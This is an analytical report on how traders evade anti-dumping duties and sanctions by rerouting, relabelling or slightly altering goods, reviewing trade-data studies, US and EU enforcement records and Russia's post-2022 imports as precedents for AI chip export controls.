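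The clearest single case is saccharin. US imports of it from China fell from $5 million in 2002 to $0.23 million in 2003, after the US imposed a duty on it. Imports from South Korea and Taiwan rose from $1.7 million to nearly $5 million, and reached $10 million in 2005. Imports of a closely related chemical without a duty did not shift in this way. China's reported exports of saccharin to South Korea and Taiwan grew only from $3 million in 2002 to $6.5 million in 2006, so they can account for less than half of the roughly $8 million increase in US imports from the two places by 2005. The rest may have come from local production, unrecorded shipments or higher prices.

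Officials want to use such figures to find suspicious trade before anyone complains. Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022) built an index for this purpose in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*. For each product under an EU duty, they added up the exporting country's sales to every third country and each third country's sales to the EU, month by month from 2010 to 2015. They tested whether the total changed while the duty was in force, compared with more than a hundred unrelated products.

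The index was tested on 18 trade flows, and the EU had opened circumvention investigations into 14 of them. It flagged 12 of those 14, which is the 86% success rate that the paper emphasises. It also flagged two of the four flows that the EU had not investigated, so it was right on 14 of 18. Calling all 18 flows suspicious would have produced the same score. The two false alarms may be cases that the EU missed, and an investigation does not prove circumvention. But a test on 18 flows, most of them already under suspicion, is weak evidence of how the index would perform on thousands of ordinary ones. The index is also crude. It adds the two legs of the trade route together, so it rises when a third country buys more Chinese goods for its own use.

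### Whether higher duties bring more rerouting

The two studies of Chinese tariffs support the first prediction, that evasion grows with the price gap, though the relationship is not linear. Fisman and Wei found that evasion responded little to the tax rate when the rate was low, rose sharply above the median rate of 34%, and rose more slowly at the highest rates. They suggest that evasion has a fixed cost, perhaps a minimum punishment, so it isn't worthwhile until the tax is high enough.

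In the Hong Kong data, the effect weakened as tariffs rose. Fisman and colleagues estimated that an extra percentage point of tariff added about 0.6 points to the Hong Kong share at a tariff of 10%, but only about 0.2 points at 40%. They mention that at high tariffs more of the evasion may become outright smuggling, which doesn't appear in the statistics. If so, the recorded figures understate evasion at the tariffs where it saves the most money.

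The evidence is thinner for anti-dumping duties themselves. Pistikou and Ketsetsidis (2024), in *How Does the Level of the Anti-Dumping Duty Affect the Trade Re-Routing*, studied 26 EU measures against China that covered 44 product codes, with duties from 7.5% to 88%. For each code, they chose three other countries that were selling more to the EU and buying more from China, and measured how closely the two flows moved together. The flows tended to move together more closely when the duty was higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When duties were higher, the two flows also moved together in more countries.

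There are several reasons to discount this. Selecting countries where both flows had grown makes the two likely to move together. The figures are annual, so the correlation for a duty imposed in 2022 can rest on three points, and there is no control group. One measure often covers several codes, so the 44 cases are not independent. There are also exceptions. Steel road wheels had a duty of 22% and one of the closest matches (0.95, through Morocco), while one type of steel tube with a duty of 55% had no match. These problems don't refute the prediction, but the best evidence for it comes from ordinary tariffs in China in the 1990s.

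### How much of the lost trade comes back

Duties cut direct trade steeply, which suggests that rerouting is not easy for everyone. If it were, duties would have little effect on total sales. Zhu compared Chinese products that became subject to US duties between 2000 and 2006 with untaxed products under the same headings. One year after the investigation began, exports of the targeted products to the United States were about half what they would otherwise have been, and from the fourth year on they were about 85% lower. By then the number of Chinese firms exporting them to the United States had also halved.

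Part of the measured fall may reflect relabelling rather than lost sales. Zhu compares the targeted products with similar ones, which are also the products that a relabelling importer would claim to be bringing in. If some exporters used the same false label in their Chinese paperwork, recorded sales of the targeted product would fall and those of the similar product would rise, so the comparison would exaggerate the loss. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and it could hardly explain a fall of 85% by itself.

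Zhu also found that exports of the targeted products to the rest of the world fell for about three years. This is compatible with Liu and Shi's findings for the same country and almost the same years. Liu and Shi measured whether two flows moved together in particular places, and a few transit countries can receive more while the total falls.

*Navigating Trade Policy Shocks* (Meng and Wang, 2023) helps to explain the fall. It tracks how Chinese firms responded from 2000 to 2015 to duties imposed by any country. Affected firms were less likely to enter new markets and more likely to leave existing ones, perhaps because they expected other governments to copy the duty. Those that stayed in a market sold more there. A duty seems to drive out many weak exporters and push stronger ones towards their existing customers. The set-up cost argument implies similar behaviour by smugglers, although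 most of these sales were presumably lawful.

The European figures look less dramatic. Pistikou and Ketsetsidis found that EU imports from China fell in 39 of their 44 product codes after the duty, by an average of about 20%, and were still lower in the latest year for 28 of those 39. The study has no comparison group, and its values are in dollars, so rising steel prices after 2020 could hide a continuing fall in tonnage.

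None of these studies subtracts rerouted goods from its estimate of the trade that the duty stopped. The elasticities suggest that rerouting was small on average, since an elasticity of 0.013 cannot offset a loss of 50% to 85%. It can be large for particular products. In the year after the saccharin duty, the increase in imports from Korea and Taiwan equalled about two thirds of the lost Chinese trade, although an unknown part of that increase was actually made there. These findings suggest that a chip control can sharply reduce direct sales while a few well-placed intermediaries profit.

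### Rerouted or relocated

A tariff on Chinese goods also gives firms a reason to build real factories in other countries. This relocation is lawful, but it can look like rerouting in trade statistics. A Vietnamese plant that assembles furniture from Chinese parts for American buyers raises both Vietnam's imports from China and its exports to the United States, as a warehouse that swaps labels does. Liu and Shi's argument that local production reduces imports from China fails if parts and finished goods share a customs code.

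The US tariffs on China in 2018 and 2019 made rerouting a large practical question, and economists have studied it most in Vietnam. In *Exports in Disguise*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025) counted trade as rerouted if Vietnam imported a product from China and exported a product with the same eight-digit code to the United States within the same quarter. They applied this test to the whole country, then to each province, then to each firm.

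Iyoha and colleagues report that 16.5% of Vietnam's exports to the United States were rerouted Chinese goods by the country-wide test, but only 1.7% by the firm test. If a shop chain in Hanoi imports Chinese chairs while a factory near Ho Chi Minh City exports its own, the country-wide test counts this as rerouting, and the firm test correctly does not. But if a company imports the chairs and sells them to a sister company, which exports them with Vietnamese papers, the firm test misses a real case of rerouting. Anyone using shell companies would produce cases like this. The true share therefore probably lies between the two figures, and the firm-level figure is best read as a minimum.

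Both tests also miss goods whose product code changes on the way, and wrongly include goods that undergo real work in Vietnam but keep the same code.

The tariffs did increase rerouting, but here too a finer test gave significantly smaller estimates. As in Fisman and Wei's study, the statistics are better for showing that evasion responds to a tariff than for measuring how much evasion there is.

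Vietnam also has records of sales between domestic firms, which can show where imported goods go next. *Just passing through* (Zou and Gong, 2026) combined these with customs data and found that both transshipment and real processing contributed to the trade through Vietnam. Transshipment rose at once, while processing mostly came later. This is plausible, since relabelling needs only a warehouse and some paperwork, whereas a factory takes time to build. A jump in trade within weeks of a new restriction is therefore better evidence of evasion than slow growth over years.

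In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) judged that transshipment through Vietnam was limited in scale, then examined how much Chinese-owned firms there had gained from the tariffs. Ownership doesn't affect which country's tariff applies, because a chair that a Chinese company really makes in Vietnam is Vietnamese. Under US chip rules, however, a buyer's ownership can determine whether a sale is allowed, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary may be barred from buying chips even if its move abroad counts as lawful relocation for tariff purposes.

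Estimates for the new US tariffs of 2025 are much larger and vary more. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (August 2026), a White House report, collects five government and private estimates that range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year. They differ mainly in what they count. The narrowest, by Goldman Sachs, counts only rerouted goods, while broader ones include other trade that moved from China to third countries. The White House accepts that some of the shift is legitimate and that the trend alone does not prove illegal transshipment.

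According to bne IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*, the Commerce Department estimated that $67 billion of Chinese goods passed through Mexico, India and Vietnam to the United States in 2025, at a cost of $28 billion in tariffs. It matched products, by eight-digit code, that entered and left the same local region in the same quarter. Like the provincial test that Iyoha and colleagues used for Vietnam, this method cannot show whether the importer and the exporter were connected. A firm-level match would probably give a much smaller number.

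In *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, the Coalition for Prosperous America estimates that only $14 billion of goods were transshipped in the first year of the new tariffs, $9 billion of them through Southeast Asia. The coalition represents American producers and favours tariffs, so it had no obvious reason to choose a low figure. It attributes 41% of the total to computers, telecommunications equipment and electrical machinery, a broad category that includes AI servers.

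A US agreement with Vietnam set a 20% tariff on Vietnamese goods and a 40% tariff on goods that officials consider transshipped, the trade newspaper Transport Topics reported. The rate therefore depends on how officials define a Vietnamese product, which matters because Chinese firms have been opening plants across the region since 2018. The gap between the two rates also gives exporters a new reason to relabel transshipped goods as Vietnamese.

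### Goods that leave no record

All these methods require a declaration to at least one customs office. Fisman and Wei note that their data miss goods smuggled past both Hong Kong and Chinese customs. Liu and Shi's estimate omits any shipment whose exporter did not report the Chinese leg, which a careful evader has good reason to hide. The absence of suspicious figures is therefore weak evidence that goods are not getting through.

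This weakness matters more for chips than for taxed goods. Goods that evade a US duty still enter American statistics, with a false origin but the correct quantity. When a chip is lawfully exported to Malaysia and then sent to China, the first leg is recorded, but any record of the second depends on Malaysian and Chinese officials. They may record it under a vague heading, or not at all if someone carries the chip in a suitcase.

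Customs codes are also too broad to identify restricted AI chips, since a six-digit code for computers covers ordinary office servers as well as those containing the chips. The difference in value between them is only a clue. Trade figures can still be suspicious when a small country imports far more servers than its data centres could use, but investigators need invoices, serial numbers or witnesses to establish who received the machines.

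## What duty enforcement records show about each tool

Trade statistics can suggest that goods are being rerouted, but investigators can also demand a firm's accounts, visit its factory and question its staff. Since the late 1980s, governments have given them several tools for such investigations. Most of the resulting official records are counts of cases, which are hard to interpret. For example, fifty rulings against goods routed through Malaysia could mean that evaders prefer Malaysia or that officials watch it more closely.

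Figures on trade before and after a measure are more useful, but they usually cover the original duty. Officials have seldom published what happened after they acted against the evasion.

| Tool | Data before and after | Other official record |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention inquiry | Trade before and after the duty, seldom after the ruling | Cases by country and method |
| Minor-alteration ruling | Little on trade, but the sequence of altered products is known | Individual rulings |
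| Country-wide finding with certificates | Trade before and after the duty, and some data on the next countries | Individual rulings |
| Customs evasion investigation | None | Cases and duties owed |
| Bonds and prepayment | Unpaid totals at several dates | Causes of non-payment |
| Whistleblower suits | None | Money recovered |
| 40% duty on transshipped goods | None | None that shows its effect |

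### Circumvention inquiries

A circumvention inquiry decides whether to extend a duty to goods it does not yet cover. In the EU, the Commission must find a change in trade that has no good economic reason apart from the duty. Vermulst explains that the Commission also needs evidence that the new imports weaken the duty's effect and are dumped. It can use the normal value from the original case, and any amount of dumping is enough. British law follows the EU approach.

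The European Commission can extend a duty to assembled goods if parts from the targeted country make up at least 60% of the value of all parts and assembly adds no more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. Suppose a workshop in Country B makes a bicycle pump from $7 of parts from Country A and $3 of other parts, and spends $2 putting them together. A's share of the parts is 70% and assembly is 17% of the cost, so the Commission can extend the duty to the pump. If the workshop instead buys $4.50 of its parts outside Country A, A's share falls to 55% and the Commission can't extend the duty. The Trade Remedies Authority's study calls these thresholds rules of thumb. Firms can plan around any fixed threshold.

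American law sets no such numbers, and Commerce has wide discretion. In 2021 it examined oil-well pipe finished in Brunei and the Philippines for the US market. It compared the investment in the finishing plants with the cost of a complete Chinese steelworks and concluded that the finishing was minor. Commerce argued that a company trying to avoid a duty would move only a small part of its operations. That is reasonable, but almost any finishing plant looks small beside a steelworks, so the choice of comparison did much to decide the case.

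The British study counted the cases from 2009 to 2021 in which an inquiry led to duties.

| Method found | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transshipment | 18 | 0 |
| Assembly in a third country | 3 | 17 |
| Assembly in the importing country | 0 | 4 |
| Minor alteration | 8 | 10 |
| Selling through an exporter with a lower duty rate | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 31 |

Chinese goods still enter the United States under false papers, despite the zero in the American column, but US customs handles those cases under a different law. Transshipment was the main method in 207 of its evasion cases by 2024. The Commerce Department also needs fewer circumvention inquiries because it names more countries at the start, an average of 2.2 per anti-dumping investigation against 1.5 in the EU. When imports shift to another country, it often opens a new case. For example, after it put duties on large washing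 machines from South Korea and Mexico in 2013, it began an investigation into washing machines from China in 2015. These differences in legal practice explain much of the difference between the two columns.

China was the original target in 29 of the 32 EU cases and the country most often involved in the American and Australian ones. In all three places, China accounts for a larger share of circumvention cases than of anti-dumping cases, and the study infers that Chinese firms are more inclined to circumvent. The difference could also be because Chinese firms usually face higher duties, which widens the price gap, or because officials look for Chinese circumvention in particular. Of the recent inquiries that Commerce opened without a complaint, all but one concerned duties on Chinese goods.

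The individual EU findings are more persuasive than the totals because many of them rest on visits and company records. The Commission went to a site in Thailand that supposedly processed tungsten electrodes and found no production there. It also found that exports of peroxosulphates, a group of industrial chemicals, had risen sharply under the name of a Chinese company that had a low duty rate but had already stopped making them. Visits can also clear companies, as when Malaysian makers of stainless steel fasteners escaped a duty because they could show real production. The trade analysis was much weaker. The British study found that officials mostly looked at graphs of imports and did not check whether similar trade had changed in the same way.

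Evaders have avoided these rulings by changing routes or products. The EU extended its duty on Chinese bicycles to Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia in 2013, and to Cambodia, Pakistan and the Philippines in 2015. It extended its duty on Chinese molybdenum wire three times, first to cover wire that came through Malaysia and later to cover wire that was less pure or thicker than the duty's wording specified. Both cases fit the second prediction, that evasion moves when a route closes. But the bicycle trade doesn't prove it, because Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market is another possible explanation. The Commission rejected that explanation, partly because much of the local factory space was unused.

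### China's ruling on American optical fibre

China opened its first circumvention investigation in March 2025, into American companies that sold optical fibre. China had an anti-dumping duty on a very low-loss fibre made to a standard called G.652, and American producers had begun to sell China a fibre made to another standard, G.654.C, which the duty did not cover. *Analysis of China's First Anti-Circumvention Determination*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that a single fibre could meet both standards, so a producer could in effect choose the label.

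According to the Chinese commerce ministry, imports of G.654.C fibre in 2024 were nearly 75 times their 2015 level and 293 times their 2018 level. If both figures are right, imports in 2018 were about a quarter of those in 2015, and the whole surge came after duty rates rose in 2018. Imports of the taxed fibre meanwhile fell almost to nothing. Since 2018, the traditional use of G.654.C, joining undersea cables to land, had taken only about 3,500 kilometres of fibre, while annual use of the taxed type in China's main telecommunications networks grew from 100,000 to 580,000 kilometres.

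This is unusually complete evidence of substitution, although the ministry published import volumes only as an index, to protect company secrets. Its evidence of harm is less convincing. The price of the untaxed fibre fell by 23% between 2020 and 2024, and the Chinese complainant's gross margin per unit on the taxed type fell by 90%, but competition among Chinese producers could have caused part of these declines. Companies were already making and exporting the untaxed fibre before the original duty case began, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Anti-Circumvention Practice and Legislation*, so it was not invented to evade the duties.

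China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2025) extended the duty to the second fibre from 4 September, and the extension was due to last until April 2028. China withdrew it from 10 November, after 67 days, and also relaxed restrictions on some foreign companies (Digitimes, *China eases trade curbs on US optical fibers, suspends entity restrictions*, 2025). Trade had no time to adjust, so the case shows how the American producers responded to a duty but not whether an anti-circumvention ruling would have stopped them.

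### A quarter of a millimetre of steel

The Mexican wire rod case is the best record of what happens when a restriction depends on a measurement. In October 2002 the United States put a duty on steel wire rod "5.00 mm or more" and less than 19 mm in diameter. The American producers who had asked for the duty explained that 5.5 mm was the smallest size anyone hot-rolled in significant quantities, so 5 mm must have seemed a safe lower limit. Deacero, a Mexican steel company which faced a 20.11% duty, then invested in making 4.75 mm rod and sold it in the United States without paying the duty.

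American producers complained in February 2011, more than eight years after the duty began. Commerce decided that the thinner rod was a minor alteration. It uses a five-part test for this:

1. the product's physical characteristics
2. what buyers expect of it
3. what they use it for
4. how sellers market and distribute it
5. what the change costs compared with the product's value

Deacero appealed, and the US trade court sent the decision back to Commerce because the rod was outside the wording of the order and had been on sale in Japan in 1998. Commerce reversed itself under protest. In April 2016 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, restored the original finding (Federal Circuit, 2016).

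The court had to decide whether a size range in a duty order stops Commerce from taxing products outside that range. In an earlier case about steel pipe, the same court had refused to let Commerce tax products that the order expressly excluded. Deacero argued that a stated range excludes everything outside it, and that a product people already knew about cannot be an "altered" version of another. The judges held that a range is not an express exclusion. They reasoned that Commerce could otherwise never act against minor alterations, since any altered product that needs a ruling lies outside the order's wording. They added that sales in Japan were irrelevant because nobody in the countries under investigation had been making rod thinner than 5.5 mm.

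The ruling has a drawback for honest exporters, who can no longer tell from an order exactly what it taxes. But the alternative was worse for the government, because changing the steel by a quarter of a millimetre saved about $200 on every $1,000 of it.

Deacero went on to ship rod thinner than 4.75 mm. According to the Commerce Department's 2018 notice *Carbon and Certain Alloy Steel Wire Rod From Mexico*, the American steelmaker Nucor, evidently having learned from the first case, asked for a ruling on Deacero's rod regardless of its minimum diameter. In a 2019 determination under the same title, the department found that rod thinner than 4.75 mm also circumvented the order. It collected duty only on rod that entered from 7 February 2018, when it opened the second inquiry, so earlier shipments of the thinner rod avoided the duty.

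Commerce later ruled on wire that had undergone one more step in Mexico. In March 2026 it found, in *Standard Steel Welded Wire Mesh from Mexico*, that certain Mexican wire was circumventing a separate order on steel mesh because companies welded it into mesh after it reached the United States. PolicyRisk's *Mexico's Welded Wire Mesh Caught Dodging US Import Taxes* lists Deacero among the exporters affected by the preliminary ruling. The original duty on rod is still in force, and SteelOrbis' *US issues final AD results on wire rod from Mexico* (2026) gives Deacero's latest rate as 14.67%.

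No published import series shows how much steel escaped the duty at each step, so the loss to the American government is unknown. The sequence of products still supports the third prediction, that goods will appear just below a sharp threshold and follow it when it moves. Chip designers have faced similar thresholds. Deacero's case also suggests that officials catch up slowly, since the first dispute took five years from complaint to final judgment.

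### Country-wide findings on steel and solar cells

Investigating companies one at a time makes little sense when any mill in a country can do the same finishing work. Commerce can extend a duty to a product from the whole country and exempt companies that certify they used no inputs, or few enough, from the country originally subject to the duty. A company that does not certify this pays the duty. This moves the burden of proof to the companies, which know where their materials came from, and gives prosecutors a signed statement to use if it is false.

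Vietnamese steel was an early large test. In 2015 the United States imposed preliminary duties on Chinese cold-rolled and corrosion-resistant steel. Commerce later reported that annual imports of cold-rolled steel from Vietnam then rose from $9 million to $215 million, and of corrosion-resistant steel from $2 million to $80 million. Much of this was Chinese steel that Vietnamese mills had rolled thinner or coated. In 2018 Commerce extended the duties on Chinese steel to all such steel from Vietnam, unless companies certified that it was not made from Chinese steel.

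Mills could comply by buying steel elsewhere, but the United States also taxed some of the alternatives. In 2019 Commerce ruled against Vietnamese products made with South Korean and Taiwanese steel. It reported that imports from Vietnam had risen by 332% for corrosion-resistant steel and 916% for cold-rolled steel since duties began on those two suppliers. Those increases overlap with those in the earlier Chinese case, so they don't measure how much trade switched after the 2018 ruling.

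Meanwhile, Commerce found Chinese steel reaching the United States through the United Arab Emirates. The British study lists India and Taiwan among the other places Commerce pursued over corrosion-resistant steel. In 2024 American producers stopped relying on extensions alone and asked for new duties on corrosion-resistant steel from ten countries, including Vietnam and the Emirates.

Solar cells followed a similar path, with larger sums at stake. The EU extended its duties on Chinese solar panels to imports from Malaysia and Taiwan. The United States, which had taxed Chinese cells since 2012, came to import most of its panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. In August 2023 Commerce found that five of the eight companies it examined were finishing Chinese products there with little processing, and it extended the duties to all four countries. Exporters could avoid the duties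 by certifying that their silicon wafers, the thin slices used to make cells, came from outside China, or that they bought no more than two of six other listed inputs there. Companies could satisfy this rule lawfully by building wafer plants in Southeast Asia.

The extension had little chance to work at first, because President Biden had suspended these duties until June 2024 to protect the panel supply. American manufacturers then sought ordinary anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on imports from the four countries and won them in 2025, with rates above 3,500% for some Cambodian producers. By July 2025 they were asking for duties on imports from India, Indonesia and Laos too. They said imports from those three countries had grown from $289 million in 2022 to $1.6 billion in 2024.

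This growth began before the new duties on the four countries, which suggests that companies moved in anticipation of them. It also includes real factories, which no anti-evasion rule forbids. Still, the total supply from Chinese-linked companies outside China seems to have recovered each time the United States closed off a country, though this took a new plant and some delay. Chip controls differ because a server leaves no trail of inputs that a mill could replace, and the certificate for a chip has to cover what the buyer will do with it later, which nobody can check when it is signed.

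### Evasion investigations by customs

The Enforce and Protect Act, a 2016 US law, lets competitors and federal agencies report suspected duty evasion to customs. Officers then examine import documents, send questionnaires and may visit the supposed factory abroad. They can impose interim measures within 90 days, such as requiring deposits at the full duty rate, and must reach a decision within about a year.

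Customs had opened 131 investigations by October 2020 and identified more than $600 million in duties owed, according to Faegre Drinker's *Understanding the Enforce and Protect Act* (2021). JD Supra's *CBP Publishes EAPA Final Rule* breaks down the 228 cases up to 2024. Transshipment was the main method in 207 (91%), China was the possible origin in 178, and 65 involved a route through Malaysia. The EU cases in the British study also pointed to Malaysia. Two enforcement agencies using different methods found the same hub, which is stronger evidence than either count alone, though industry complaints may influence both agencies.

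Customs rarely clears an importer it has investigated. All of its first 14 final decisions went against the importer, according to International Trade Insights' *CBP Announces That Garlic and Pipe Fittings Importers Are Evading Antidumping* (2020). These decisions are weak evidence of how common evasion is, because officers open an investigation only if an allegation reasonably suggests evasion. Weak complaints and cases nobody reported are therefore left out.

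The most recent figures are harder to interpret. In 2026 customs announced that it had uncovered more than $1 billion in duties owed, four times the programme's annual average (HSToday, *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion Under Enforce and Protect Act*). It had issued 14 decisions that year, on goods from solar cells to metal lockers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Reports More Than $1 Billion in Duties Owed Under EAPA* (2026) notes that customs did not state what period the sum covers. If the 14 decisions account for it, the average is over $70 million each, compared with less than $5 million per investigation in the years to 2020. A few very large importers could cause such a jump even if the amount of evasion had not changed. Customs had already described one of its 2025 cases as the largest in its history (Bianchi, 2025, *CBP Touts (Some) Dumping Evasion Wins*).

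Finding that a company owes duties also doesn't mean that customs will collect them. A 2024 report by the Treasury Department's inspector general, *CBP Needs to Enhance its Monitoring and Tracking of the Outcomes*, recommended that customs better track how its investigations into underpaid duties end. Without that tracking, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme recovers money or mostly produces bills for companies that no longer exist.

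These investigations can fail because they are slow and because importers can disappear. The Commerce Department sent customs its first allegation, about Indian threaded rod, in August 2025, and customs confirmed the evasion on 30 July 2026 (Commerce Department, 2026). A shell company can import a lot of steel in eleven months, although the initial measures limit this.

The government has recently begun to focus on who importers are. A presidential order published in June (Federal Register, 2026) requires customs to identify importers correctly. In August, the customs agency, CBP (2026), announced that it would check the information given by new and existing importers and could cancel the registration of any importer that gave false information. The fourth prediction implies that these checks will work for a while against each registered name. Their lasting effect depends on whether officers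 check the people behind a new registration.

### Bonds and unpaid bills

In fiscal years 2003 to 2006, Customs collected more than 99% of all duties due. But 55% of the $939 million in anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties that it billed after the goods had entered the country went unpaid. The unpaid share is much smaller in the GAO's 2019 totals, at somewhat under a fifth, probably because those totals include deposits that importers had already paid at the border.

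In 2008, GAO's *Agencies Believe Strengthening International Agreements to Improve Collection of Antidumping* put unpaid duties at more than $600 million. It attributed them to final bills that come years late, low rates that new exporters could obtain too easily, bonds that were too small, and the little information importers had to give about themselves. Importers may also be based abroad, but the American agencies thought better treaties for collecting from them would achieve little.

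The bond is a promise by an insurance company, called a surety, to pay if the importer does not. The standard bond is 10% of the duties and fees the importer paid in the previous year, with a minimum of $50,000. A new importer that brings in $10 million of pumps at a provisional rate of 5% pays $500,000 and needs a $50,000 bond. If the final rate is 60%, it owes another $5.5 million, of which the bond covers less than 1%. This importer closely fits Shavell's argument about firms with few assets.

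Exporters that had not been selling when the duty began could request their own rate through a new-shipper review. An exporter could make one small sale at a high price, receive a very low rate based on that sale, and then ship large quantities. During the review, buyers could post a bond instead of a cash deposit. Congress ended the bond option in 2016 and tightened the rules on what counts as a genuine sale.

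US Trade Monitor's *GAO Report Reveals Deficiencies in Process for Collecting Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019) argues that the old loophole accounts for much of the unpaid duties and that Congress has largely closed it. It adds that customs and the sureties are still disputing another large part in court. A bond does not serve its purpose if the surety refuses to pay.

The unpaid total rose from $2.3 billion in 2015 to $4.5 billion in 2019, but this rise is a poor measure of whether the 2016 law worked. Bills arrive years after the goods, so most of those in the 2019 total were for imports that predate the law. Old debts also stay in the total, even though customs expects to collect few of them. A fair test would track each year's imports separately, before and after 2016.

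In 2008, the GAO had offered Congress the more drastic option of fixing the duty when goods enter, as other countries do. The final amount would match the actual dumping less closely, but importers would have no later bill to escape. The American system appears to produce more accurate rates in exchange for a good deal of non-payment.

### Whistleblower suits

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when a company has knowingly cheated it. The act covers false customs declarations because they conceal a debt to the government. A company that loses the case owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the person who sued usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The government can take over the case or leave the plaintiff to pursue it.

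Private lawsuits bring in evidence that customs data cannot supply. Employees know about false invoices, and competitors notice a price too low to include the duty. Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, sued its competitor Sigma for importing Chinese fittings under a description that avoided the duty. A jury found Sigma liable, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the judgment of about $26 million.

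The Justice Department started a Trade Fraud Task Force in August 2025 and relies heavily on this law. IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026) put the task force's first-year total at more than $1 billion. Buchwald's *Trump task force uncovers more than $1 billion in trade fraud* found that $150 million of that was losses alleged in pending cases. The rest combines settlements, penalties, restitution and seized assets from trade fraud of all kinds, so the amounts from anti-dumping cases and from whistleblowers are unknown. The total may also overlap with the $1 billion that customs announced.

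A new programme also rewards some reports that fall outside the False Claims Act, but Sidley's *DOJ Expands Trade Fraud Enforcement After $1 Billion Milestone* explains that the programme gives priority to health care.

Lawyers who bring such suits for a share of the award have no reason to sue a company without assets, and they can win only by proving that the defendant knew, or recklessly ignored, that the declaration was false. Companies can also shield themselves by having a small importer file the customs form. Large firms have paid large sums, and to that extent the suits support one half of the fifth prediction, that liability works on those with something to lose. Nobody has measured whether these firms' competitors then became more careful.

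### The 40% duty on transshipped goods

On 31 July 2025 President Trump ordered a 40% duty on goods that customs found had been sent through another country to escape the new country-by-country tariffs. The duty replaced the ordinary new tariff and was added to other duties and fines. Customs could not reduce the penalties. The order also called for a list, every six months, of the countries and facilities that evaders used. It did not define transshipment, so importers were unsure whether the duty could apply to goods made in a Vietnamese factory with many Chinese parts.

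It is unclear whether customs ever charged the 40% duty on a shipment, and no public trade series separates its effect from that of the tariffs it was meant to protect. In any case, the duty raised only the penalty for getting caught. Officers still had to prove the rerouting with the same staff and documents as before, and under the evader's condition a heavier penalty deters little when the chance of interception stays low.

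The duty was based on an emergency-powers law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this law does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Customs began refunding the money. Diaz Trade Law (2026) reported that the great majority of the emergency tariffs qualified for refunds from 29 June. According to Mann Publications, refunds and interest on the first 8.3 million entries that customs had recalculated came to about $35 billion. An importer that had paid the 40% duty would presumably have a claim as well. The judgment left anti-dumping duties and the older tools for protecting them in force, because those duties are based on a separate law.

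## What happened to trade after the 2022 controls on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan banned sales to Russia of industrial equipment, luxury products and dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses), including semiconductors. The bans covered 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). China, Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates did not join, so Russian buyers had several large trading countries to turn to. The episode is the largest recent test of an export ban and the closest precedent for the AI chip controls that has detailed trade data.

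### Routes through the Caucasus and Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, studied monthly exports from the EU and Britain between January 2017 and December 2023. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods against other goods, and exports to Russia or those three countries against exports to the rest of the world. A boom in Armenia that raised imports of all goods would not count as rerouting.

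European exports to Russia more than halved. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose 20–45% more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

Many of these goods never reached the destination country on their papers. A lorry from Germany to the Kyrgyz Republic can cross Russia on the way and unload there. Before the war, the three neighbours recorded importing about as much from Europe as Europe recorded sending them. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of the two years. For one group of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95% to 17%. Chupilkin and colleagues ran the same test on EU trade with India, which has no border with the customs union, and found no significant rise in missing goods.

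The extra exports to the three neighbours made up less than 10% of the fall in direct sales to Russia. For more than 450 product lines, however, they made up over half of the fall, and for portable computers they exceeded it. Rerouting was also small on average but large for some goods in the studies of anti-dumping duties. In 2022 the additional imports from advanced economies were equivalent to 8–11% of national income in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic, so neither government had much reason to look closely at where the goods went.

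### How much of the lost trade came back

Most rerouting went through other places, and Russian customs records give a better view of it. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual shipments from 2016 to 2023 that include the goods' trademarks. The trademark matters because an American-branded phone may be made in China and sold by a trader in Dubai without ever entering the United States. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. By 2023, sales through traders in neutral countries had made up for about a fifth of the loss in industrial and dual-use goods, and a switch to neutral brands of the same products for another 23–40%.

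Egorov and colleagues also used Russian customs data, but compared goods by country of manufacture. Imports of sanctioned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55% relative to other imports. Imports of the same products from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Overall, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so the new supplies replaced about half of the loss.

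The two studies roughly agree on the total but not on what Russia was buying. Egorov and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase from friendly countries to rerouted goods, about two thirds of them made in countries that had banned the sale. In the trademark study, switching to other brands counted for more than rerouting. The disagreement may come partly from how each study classifies goods made in one country under a brand from another. What Russia bought affects how much harm the controls did, because a Russian factory that gets the same German machine through Turkey only pays more, while one that has to use a substitute may also get a worse machine.

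Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

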